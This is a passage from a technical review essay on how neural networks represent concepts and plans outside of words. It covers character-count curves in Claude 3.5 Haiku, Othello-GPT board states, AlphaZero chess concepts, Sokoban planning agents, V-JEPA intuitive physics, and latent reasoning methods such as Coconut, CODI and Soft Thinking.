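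In the main example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, does this reliably after seeing a few lines of the same width.

The researchers began with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a standard tool for finding features without deciding in advance what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a hidden state *h* from a large learned dictionary of directions *d<sub>i</sub>*. It gives each direction a strength *f<sub>i</sub>* of zero or more and forms the reconstruction *ĥ* = *b* + Σ *f<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>*, where *b* is a constant vector. In the classic version, training minimises

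‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f<sub>i</sub>*.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so most strengths end up at zero. The constant λ sets the balance between the two penalties. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and work out what it seems to track. Circuit tracing also estimates how strongly each active feature excites or inhibits later ones, and presents the result for one prompt as an attribution graph.

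For the aluminium example, the graph linked features for the current position and the line width to features for the space remaining, and those to the line break. Ten features tracked the position, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. They then averaged the hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation, and within them the averages formed a continuous, twisting curve.

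A coiled curve can keep 150 counts apart using vectors of similar length. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart, or the vectors for high counts would have to be enormous. The model can also rotate the curve to compare it with a second curve, which represents the width of the line. Some attention heads, the parts of a layer that fetch information from earlier positions, rotate one curve against the other so that they line up when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output gives the number of characters left. In later layers, the space left and the length of the next word lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

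Three interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions seriously harmed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count of 42 with the average state for another count changed whether the model predicted a break. The third intervention, a kind of optical illusion, used pairs of @ signs, which can mark a place to start counting from in records of code changes. The researchers inserted these pairs into the aluminium example without changing its line length. The attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break then attended partly to the signs, and the model no longer predicted the break properly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols.

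If a misleading cue can throw off a count in this specific way, the count is a good candidate for a representation. It is not a word in the text, though it is easy to put into words, as in "42 characters so far".

### What sparse autoencoders miss

The ten position features reconstruct the curve well, with slight kinks. But someone who saw only a list of ten features with overlapping ranges would not learn that they trace a single curve, or that the model rotates it. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax", but they still found the features useful. Their earlier attempt to understand the task with probes alone went badly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, and they learned from the features what to look for.

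The training objective encourages this fragmentation. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders trained only on points on a circle. Their loss kept falling as they covered the circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc, and the improvement levelled off only after dozens of features. A sparse autoencoder trained on a real model might therefore use much of its dictionary on a few common curves and miss rarer features.

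Some of the lost structure can be recovered. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that each dictionary entry is a single direction, and that nothing in the training objective keeps the pieces of a curved object together. But by analysing which features tend to be active together, the study recovered groups of features for colours, temperature and political bias. This helps with curves whose pieces are in the dictionary. A representation spread thinly over many directions is harder to recover, because a penalty on activity discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. The part it leaves out may end up in the reconstruction error, which researchers rarely try to interpret.

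### A board inside a list of moves

Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters, is the classic case of a model that represents a situation and not just a quantity. Othello is a game on 64 squares in which players capture each other's discs by flipping them to their own colour. Researchers trained the model to predict legal moves from the moves so far, without giving it a picture of the board (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). For each square, a probe (a small neural network) could determine from the model's hidden states whether the square was black, white or empty. When the researchers changed the hidden states to fit a different position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

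Linear probes had done poorly, and a more powerful probe might compute some of the board state itself instead of reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely removed this doubt by changing the labels. The Othello model predicts moves for both players in turn, and it represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were highly accurate by the fourth layer. Simply shifting the model's activations along the directions these probes found was enough to change its predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that a linear probe worked even on a single-layer version of the model.

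The first researchers had looked for the board as a spectator would describe it. A probe can miss information that the model represents in a different way, which is a problem for anyone studying representations less familiar than a game board.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained a wider range of models on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and claims more direct evidence that they learn the layout of the board.

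### World model or bag of rules?

Critics of such claims suspect that what looks like a model of the world is a collection of local rules. An Othello player could find many legal moves without picturing the board, using rules like "if this square was taken last move and its neighbour is mine, the next one along is probably available". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) likewise argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron it lists promotes tokens such as "5" and "05", and the paper classifies it partly as a rule for results between 4 and 6.

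The Othello interventions are hard to reconcile with rules that go directly from past moves to the next one. Changing the stored state of a square leaves the list of past moves the same, so such rules would still give the same predictions. The model instead predicts moves that fit the altered board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the earlier findings as a two-step procedure in which the model updates its board, then uses it to predict legal moves. The study also looks for individual neurons that follow rules. Such rules are compatible with a stored board, because a model could use many local rules to fill in each square and many more to read moves off the finished board.

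Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama, about 0.2% of the layer, account for most of what the layer contributes to addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons left it at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on a circle with that period. One of the neurons fires when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, so it looks like a heuristic when examined without the others.

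The objection is stronger when it concerns how far a mechanism extends. In tests by Todd and colleagues, Llama answered every month question correctly when the month's number and the offset added up to 12 or less, but it did much worse on larger totals. Training on totals up to 24 helped mainly with totals up to 36. A general procedure for counting around the year would also work on larger totals. The weak step may be converting the sum to a month, since Feucht and colleagues often found a correct sum inside the model when its answer was wrong.

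The evidence is thinner for maps of space and time. Gurnee and colleagues point to earlier findings that dates of the year and the years of the twentieth century lie on curves much like the one for character counts. But Fu and colleagues cite work by Karkada and others showing that similar geometry for months, years and locations arises in word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. Karkada's group traced the geometry to a symmetry in how often words occur together. For months, this frequency depends roughly on how far apart the two months are, not which two they are. A map can therefore form without any computation that uses it. Only an intervention could show that a language model relies on its map to work out, for example, which of two cities is further north.

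### Concepts shared between languages

A concept that belongs to no particular language would be non-linguistic in a different sense. In 2025 Anthropic reported from its circuit tracing that Claude shares features across English, French and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages, according to a summary by the programmer Willison (2025). *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a review of the full study by the blogger ht0324, describes how the researchers could separately replace the operation (a synonym instead of an antonym), the word it applied to ("hot" instead of "small") or the language of the answer. Replacing the operation took about the same strength of intervention in every language, which suggests that the researchers were changing a representation the languages share. Language-specific features were mostly near the input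 and output.

Other researchers conclude that the representations shared across languages are closer to English. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) converted intermediate states into words while models processed French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For words that carried much of the meaning, the states came close to English first and to the target language only later. Steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to influence the output, also worked better with vectors computed from English text than from text in the language in use. *LinguaMap* (2026) lists similar results for Llama 2 and counts Anthropic's study among those that found English to be the default.

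These findings conflict less than they seem to. A method that translates states into tokens has to label a shared concept with some token, and in a model trained mostly on English, the nearest one will often be English. The steering result is harder to explain this way because it doesn't depend on translating states into tokens. English probably does shape the shared representations, but they can form without it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) varied the mixture of languages in training and found shared representations even when there was no English or no dominant language. Changing a small set of features in the final layers switched the language of the output.

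But a representation can be independent of any one language and still depend on language. All three languages in Anthropic's study have words for "small" and "opposite", and a model trained on text learned both concepts from how people use those words. Some shared features may even be about language itself. Anthropic mentions earlier hints of shared grammatical mechanisms in smaller models, and a feature for the plural could serve English and French equally well and have no use outside language. To show that a representation is independent of language, researchers would need to compare the states that text produces with states produced by something other than text.

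Gemma 4 accepts images as well as text, so Juan and colleagues presented the same sums in both formats. The directions that controlled the answer in one format recovered only 53.2% of the effect in the other, but 91.4% after a single rotation and rescaling. The model therefore arranges numbers in much the same way for both formats, though in different coordinates. However, the pictures showed printed digits with a plus or minus sign, so the result leaves open whether the same arrangement would arise from a picture of 52 apples.

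## What do systems that work with boards, images and physical scenes show?

A language model learns almost everything from text, so even its circular representations of numbers and the concepts it shares between languages may come partly from words. Other AI systems learn without any text. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy. People designed it and gave it the rules, but the rest of its chess knowledge did not come from language.

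### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. Before each move, the search uses the network repeatedly to explore possible continuations. During training, the network learns to predict the moves the search selects and the results of the games.

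McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, asked whether the network represents concepts that human players talk about. They took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many concepts in each position. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, were calculated with formulas that programmers had written for Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They then trained a linear probe for each concept at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training.

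Many concepts were hard to read from the raw board or from an untrained network, but became much easier to read after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Probes for a threat of checkmate on the next move kept improving in deeper layers, which suggests the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search. When the researchers tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the piece counts alone, the fitted value of each piece settled close to the one beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

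McGrath and colleagues point out that probes like these show correlation, not causation. The probes could find only concepts that someone had already defined, and their accuracy usually stopped rising about halfway through the network. When the researchers split the hidden states into recurring patterns without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers, which makes those layers a good place to look for any concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

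### Concepts missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one agent can pass to another to help it solve a task, and assume AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its hidden states.

They started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The knowledge behind such a disagreement is probably something AlphaZero learned late. In each position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search chose with lines that it judged clearly worse. They then looked for a direction *v* that separates them:

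minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> subject to *v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>−</sup> for every *t*.

Here *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>+</sup> is the hidden state after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>−</sup> is the state at the same point in a rejected line. Minimising ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub>, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, keeps most of them at zero. The zero vector would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version needs a margin. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

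Many directions found in this way apply to only one position or restate something players already know. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could help another network. They collected more positions that satisfied the same inequalities and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in less than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It learned much more from them than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

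To test the concepts for novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. At layer 19, the hidden states from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of directions, using each set separately. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

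"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. Both sets of positions passed through AlphaZero's own network, so the filter compares the positions that arise in play rather than the ideas players know. A grandmaster might know an idea that rarely appears in games.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The pupils were four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, with no name or explanation for the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

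| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That error looks too small, because the changes are whole numbers of puzzles, and with eight gains, three ties and two losses it cannot be much below 0.3. If we count only the direction of each change, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about one time in nine.

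The study also had no control group of players who saw AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves, though they think players at this level are hard to influence in this way. The student network had such a control, so the evidence that the concepts are teachable is better for networks than for people. The researchers describe the human study as a proof of concept, which seems right. The study makes it plausible that experts can learn something new from AlphaZero's internal states, but it doesn't show how often or how reliably they can do so.

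One of the puzzles illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempts Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's idea in all four puzzles for this concept, then found it in two of four new ones.

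The grandmaster could easily discuss the plan in words afterwards. It is harder to say what the puzzles for one concept have in common. Schut and colleagues summarise another concept as, roughly, manoeuvres that span the whole board, and they warn that such labels oversimplify. These concepts are therefore good candidates for knowledge that has no name. The study doesn't show that they can't be put into words, because Schut and colleagues taught them only by example and didn't test whether a written explanation would have worked as well.

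There is also some evidence that AlphaZero uses directions of this kind. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero solved more puzzles on a theme when its hidden states were pushed towards the matching concept vector. But these were familiar themes that people had already labelled. The evidence for the new concepts comes mainly from teaching them.

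### Plans in a box-pushing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around walls and onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. A type of agent called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) learns to play the game well from rewards alone, without a separate model that predicts the effects of its moves. Its hidden state has a cell for every square of the board and carries over from one move to the next.

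A game-playing agent might play by reflex, using a large stock of learned responses that lead straight from the current board to the next move. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a planning agent must also form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them guide what it does.

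The researchers trained small probes to predict from a single cell whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board. Their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board.

Being able to predict an agent's later moves doesn't rule out reflex, because a reflexive agent's future moves also follow from the current board. The researchers therefore made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each level, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation on an unchanged board. The plan the probes decoded became more accurate over those rounds, even though a reflex would have had nothing new to respond to. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra time only once it represented its future moves well.

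Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. To the hidden state *g* of a square they added the vector *w* that a probe had learned for a particular prediction:

*g*′ = *g* + *w*.

On squares along the short route, *w* stood for "never goes here", and at the start of the long route it stood for the direction of that route. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the agent's third layer, interventions on the agent's own route succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. When the routes were for a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The box intervention was weaker in the first layer, where it succeeded 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

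In the examples the researchers show, the decoded arrows also moved to the long route, as expected if the agent had formed a different plan. This counts against the possibility that the "never" signal, which they repeated at every step, was just blocking the short route each time.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was less complete because it came mainly from examples of the agent abandoning a blocked route. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism for this in another agent of the same design, without using probes. The hidden state has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them store planned paths. One channel, for example, is active on squares from which a box will later move right.

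The agent builds a route in these channels one square at a time:

- It marks a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
- Learned filters extend these marks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If "right" is active on one square, a filter activates it on the next square to the right. Weaker filters handle turns, so the agent tends to go straight while it can.
- Obstacles produce negative values, and the same filters carry these back along the route. This erases the last few steps and lets another route emerge.
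- When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Some channels also track timing. If two boxes must pass through the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the second push until the first is over.

The most direct evidence against reflex comes from erasing the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues deleted what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, while the agent could still see the board and recompute what it needed from it. This would not have affected an agent that relied only on the current board, but the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Deleting the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and deleting a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

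The researchers also strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, which let an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. This would be surprising if the agent had merely memorised responses to small boards.

So the agent plans without language, although its plans are easy to put into words, such as "push this box right twice, then down". Taufeeque and colleagues found that the main path-storing results also held in four more networks. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simpler type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

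### Surprise at impossible events

V-JEPA, a model from Meta, learns from ordinary videos rather than from boards with exact rules and a small number of squares. Researchers hide part of a video. An encoder turns the video into vectors, and a predictor tries to produce the vectors for the hidden part rather than its pixels. Because the encoder and predictor learn together, the vectors can leave out unpredictable detail, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

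*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. In one pair of videos, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out the other side or vanishes. V-JEPA predicts the vectors for the next frames, and the distance between its predictions and the vectors for the actual frames measures surprise. The model is correct if this distance is larger for the impossible video.

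V-JEPA, with no training for the task, was right 98% of the time on a benchmark called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Guessing would give the right answer half the time. A version trained on only 128 hours of video also did better than chance on IntPhys. On that benchmark's private test set, V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online, and both did worse when the impossible event happened out of sight.

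The average scores combine very different results. A smaller V-JEPA model averaged 85.7% on IntPhys videos about whether hidden objects continue to exist, compared with 51.4% for untrained networks. But on GRASP it was not significantly better than untrained networks at detecting a change of colour, an object passing through another, or an impossible collision. On InfLevel, it showed no significant gain for gravity or solidity. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the model receives too few frames per second to follow such events. They also chose the length of video shown before each prediction that gave the best result for each model and property, so these scores are close to a best case.

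Garrido and colleagues conclude that a network can learn intuitive physics from video without built-in knowledge of objects. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) is more sceptical, and the weak results for collisions and solidity give its view some support. Infants also push, drop and squeeze things, whereas a model trained only on video gets no data about the effects of its own actions.

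The study also compared V-JEPA with models that handle both text and video, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did little better than untrained networks. This is weak evidence that language hinders physical understanding. The researchers could not measure surprise in these models, so they showed them both videos and asked which was impossible. A model might represent the vanished ball and still fail to report it. The models are also old, and Garrido and colleagues say the result doesn't show that language models can't learn physics.

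The scores alone don't show that V-JEPA keeps track of the hidden ball as an object. An intervention like those in Sokoban would be better evidence. A researcher could change the ball's position as represented in the model's hidden state, then check whether the model now predicts that the ball will emerge somewhere else.

### How far this applies to language models

These systems show that neural networks can represent concepts and plans that they did not learn from words, but they don't show that language models do so to the same extent. AlphaZero had no human words for chess ideas, and even Othello-GPT, which learned to represent the board from lists of moves, was not trained on ordinary language. A language model has a large vocabulary and is trained extensively to predict words, so word-like states may often be the easiest ones for it to use.

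Whether a network can use extra time to plan also depends on its design. The Sokoban agent repeats the same layers several times per move and carries its state forward, so it can improve a plan while it stands still. An ordinary transformer can't do this without writing tokens, so giving it more time without letting it write is not equivalent to letting the Sokoban agent wait.

Some of the methods should transfer to language models more easily than the findings. A researcher could erase a suspected plan while leaving the prompt intact, or replace it with another plan and see whether the model follows it for many steps. But the plan would be harder to locate, because a language model's hidden state isn't laid out like a board, as the Sokoban agent's is, with each cell corresponding to a square. The chess method also needs a reliable way to tell good lines of play from bad ones. An equivalent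 test is often available in mathematics and programming, but not in most conversations.

### Pictures between the words

People often solve spatial problems by picturing them, such as whether a sofa will fit through a door. Some multimodal models, which handle both text and images, can draw a picture as an intermediate step. Since 2025, researchers have also tried to give models something closer to a mental image, by letting them insert vectors between the words without drawing anything. One motive, given by Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *The Latent Space*, a survey of reasoning in vectors, is that turning everything into words can lose fine detail, especially when images are involved.

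*Machine Mental Imagery* (2025) introduced a method of this kind called Mirage, which trains a model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to write the surrounding text and to produce vectors that match compressed visual features from helpful intermediate pictures. In the second, training corrects only the text, so the vectors can change freely if that helps the model reach the answer. Mirage consistently did better than models that reasoned only in text on four spatial reasoning benchmarks.

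That gain has several possible explanations. The vectors might carry useful visual information. They might instead work like filler tokens, giving the model more positions at which to compute. Or training on the pictures might have improved the model's spatial reasoning in general, in which case it could do just as well without the vectors.

A swap like the one Brauer and colleagues tried on filler tokens could help tell these apart. Researchers would replace the vectors with ones from a different problem, or with the same fixed vectors every time, and check whether the answers stay as good or change to fit the other problem.

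*Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) argues that visual imagination is useful but that hidden vectors do not yet provide it. According to the paper, the compression in Mirage tends to blur the details that distinguish one image from another. Training the vectors to match a complete set of visual features avoids the compression, but when the model is in use the vectors can then collapse, meaning that they come out much the same for every problem and can carry little more information than a row of dots. A later method, Monet, is designed to preserve more information by letting the training signal flow back only through the vectors.

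Even if a swap changed the answers as predicted, the vectors might not be pictures. The second stage of Mirage's training doesn't require them to stay close to any image, so they could come to encode any information that helps the model produce what comes next, including words.

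## How does a model reason by passing vectors instead of words?

Mirage places vectors between the words of a written answer. A method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", replaces the written reasoning steps with vectors. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta and the University of California, San Diego introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They argue that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning. An ordinary model spends nearly the same computation on every word.

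### Coconut

An ordinary language model converts the last-layer hidden state *h<sub>t</sub>* at position *t* into probabilities for the next token:

p(*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) = softmax(*W h<sub>t</sub>*).

The matrix *W* gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model then picks a token and looks up its embedding *e*(*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub>), the vector that represents that token at the bottom of the stack. Coconut leaves out the choice of a token:

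- ordinary model: next input = *e*(*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub>)
- Coconut: next input = *h<sub>t</sub>*

A continuous thought is a hidden state that the model feeds back into its first layer as the next input. A marker after the question switches the model from text to continuous thoughts, and another switches it back. Hao and colleagues tried letting a small classifier decide when to switch back, but a fixed number of thoughts worked about as well. Because each thought goes through the layers again, it adds sequential computation, as a written reasoning token does. Dots and other filler tokens can't do this.

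The model has to learn to use these inputs, and it does so in stages. Take a problem from GSM8k, a set of school maths questions. John lets his grass grow from 2 to 4 inches, at half an inch a month, and then pays $100 to have it cut back to 2. How much does he pay per year? The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2, 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4, 12 ÷ 4 = 3 and 100 × 3 = 300. Training goes as follows:

1. The model learns to write all four steps.
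2. The researchers delete the first step and put two continuous thoughts in its place. The model has to write the other three.
3. They delete the second step and then the third, adding two thoughts each time.
4. They delete whatever writing is left, so the model goes from the question to the answer through six thoughts.

At each stage, training measures only how well the model predicts the remaining text. The first two vectors can therefore contain anything that helps with that prediction, and they don't have to encode "4 − 2 = 2".

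Hao and colleagues tested this on the small language model GPT-2. They used GSM8k and two logic tasks about made-up categories. In ProntoQA, the model judges whether a statement such as "Stella is not floral" is true. In ProsQA, it receives facts like "every terpus is a brimpus" and must decide, for example, whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. An average ProsQA question contains 36 such facts, most of which don't lead to the answer.

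| Accuracy of GPT-2 | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's stages, but no thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Coconut's stages, with filler tokens | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Coconut took far fewer steps than written reasoning, counting each thought or token as a step. It used 8.2 steps instead of 25.0 on GSM8k, 9.0 instead of 92.5 on ProntoQA, and 14.2 instead of 49.4 on ProsQA. But it was clearly less accurate on GSM8k.

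The last two rows suggest that most of the 20-point advantage over written reasoning on ProsQA came from the training schedule, although the paper presents the result as evidence for continuous thoughts. A model that went through the same stages without continuous thoughts scored 95.5%. Continuous thoughts made more difference on GSM8k, where Coconut scored 10 points higher than the version with filler tokens. Both versions went through the same stages, so feeding the hidden state back probably accounts for that gain.

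### CODI

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blame Coconut's weakness at maths on its stages. If the model forgets something at one stage, or fails to learn it fully, the error carries over into the next. CODI trains in a single stage, by a technique called self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it writes out the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. In both roles it reaches the words "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's. The quantity to minimise is

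*L* = α*L*<sub>teacher</sub> + β*L*<sub>student</sub> + γ*L*<sub>KD</sub>, where *L*<sub>KD</sub> = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*l*</sub> |*h*<sup>*l*</sup><sub>teacher</sub> − *h*<sup>*l*</sup><sub>student</sub>|.

The first two terms measure how badly the model predicts the text in each role. The third is the distance between the two sets of hidden states, averaged over the *M* layers. The constants α, β and γ weight the three terms. Training treats the teacher's states as fixed in the third term, so that term's gradient passes only through the student's states.

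The colon is a useful place to compare them because the teacher's hidden state has by then drawn on all the written steps. The researchers leave the last step out of the teacher's chain because it contains the answer, which the teacher could copy. When they left it in, accuracy on GSM8k fell from 43.7% to 31.7%.

With GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% accuracy, almost matching the 44.1% that the same model reached by writing out its equations. Without the comparison at the colon, CODI scored 24.5%. The larger Llama 3.2 1B scored only 55.6% with CODI, compared with 61.6% with written equations. CODI was 2.7 times as fast as writing the equations and 5.9 times as fast as writing full explanations. Accuracy peaked at six thoughts in both CODI and Coconut, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the typical number of steps in the problems.

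In CODI, the six thought vectors can contain anything, as long as they bring the hidden states at the colon close to the teacher's. A small extra network also transforms each hidden state before the model feeds it back, so the input can be quite different from anything the last layer normally produces.

### Soft Thinking

The third method needs no training. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, let the model calculate its usual probabilities for the next token, but instead of picking one they feed back a weighted average of the embeddings:

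*ẽ* = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub> e*(*k*).

Suppose a model working out 43 × 34 gives the next token a 0.7 probability of being "4" and a 0.3 probability of being "30". The next input is 0.7 times the embedding of "4" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "30". In practice, the method keeps only the most probable tokens, 10 or 15 in the best settings, and rescales their probabilities to add up to one.

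Soft Thinking limits what the vector can contain much more than Coconut or CODI does. Every Soft Thinking input is a weighted average of token embeddings, so a short list of tokens with percentages describes it completely. A Coconut thought can be any vector that the last layer can produce, and there may be no such list for it.

The restriction has a practical benefit. In small models the input and output layers often share the same vectors, so a hidden state from the top makes some sense as an input. Zhang and colleagues say this is usually not so above about 7 billion parameters. When they fed raw hidden states back into QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, without any training, it got no problems right and ran on to the length limit every time. Mixtures of embeddings worked much better, but they are still unlike anything the model saw in training, and after a while it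 may start repeating itself. The researchers therefore monitor the entropy of the probabilities,

*H*(*p*) = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* log *p<sub>k</sub>*,

which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token. If it stays low for a set number of steps, they end the reasoning and ask for the answer.

Soft Thinking raised QwQ-32B's average on four maths and science benchmarks from 83.8% to 86.3%, and its correct solutions were 11.6% shorter. A version of Llama 70B trained for reasoning improved from 81.3% to 82.4%. These gains are less impressive than they look. Nearly two-thirds of QwQ's gain came from AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition where its score rose by the equivalent of two problems. Always choosing the most probable token, with no mixing, was enough to gain one of those two. Zhang and colleagues also tried several stopping rules for Soft Thinking and reported the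 best result, which gave it an advantage over ordinary reasoning.

### Several paths in one vector

Researchers hope all three methods will do more than save tokens. A written step commits the model to one option, while a vector could represent several at once and let the model pursue them together. They call this superposition, by analogy with quantum mechanics.

Hao and colleagues compare the behaviour of a model that reasons in vectors to breadth-first search, which explores every branch one step at a time. They found signs of this in a ProsQA question about Alex, who is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus. When they stopped the model after one thought in vector form and made it write the next step, the most likely category was lempus, with a probability of 0.33. After two thoughts, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to rorpus, which follows from grimpus because every grimpus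 is a rorpus. A search that followed only the most likely option at each step would have continued from lempus. However, a model that is merely unsure will also spread its probabilities over several words, even if it isn't exploring any of them.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that such a search is possible in principle. They study graph reachability. The prompt lists the arrows of a graph, a starting node *r* and two other nodes, and the model must say which of the two it can reach from *r* by following arrows. Let *V<sub>c</sub>* be the set of nodes within *c* steps of *r*, and let *u<sub>v</sub>* be the embedding of node *v*. Zhu and colleagues construct a transformer with just two layers whose *c*-th continuous thought is

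*t<sub>c</sub>* = (1/√|*V<sub>c</sub>*|) Σ<sub>*v*∈*V<sub>c</sub>*</sub> *u<sub>v</sub>*,

the sum of the embeddings of all the nodes reached so far, scaled to length 1. Their theorem says that one fixed set of weights solves the problem for every graph up to a chosen size, once the number of thoughts is large enough to cover the graph's diameter *D*, the largest number of steps between any two connected nodes.

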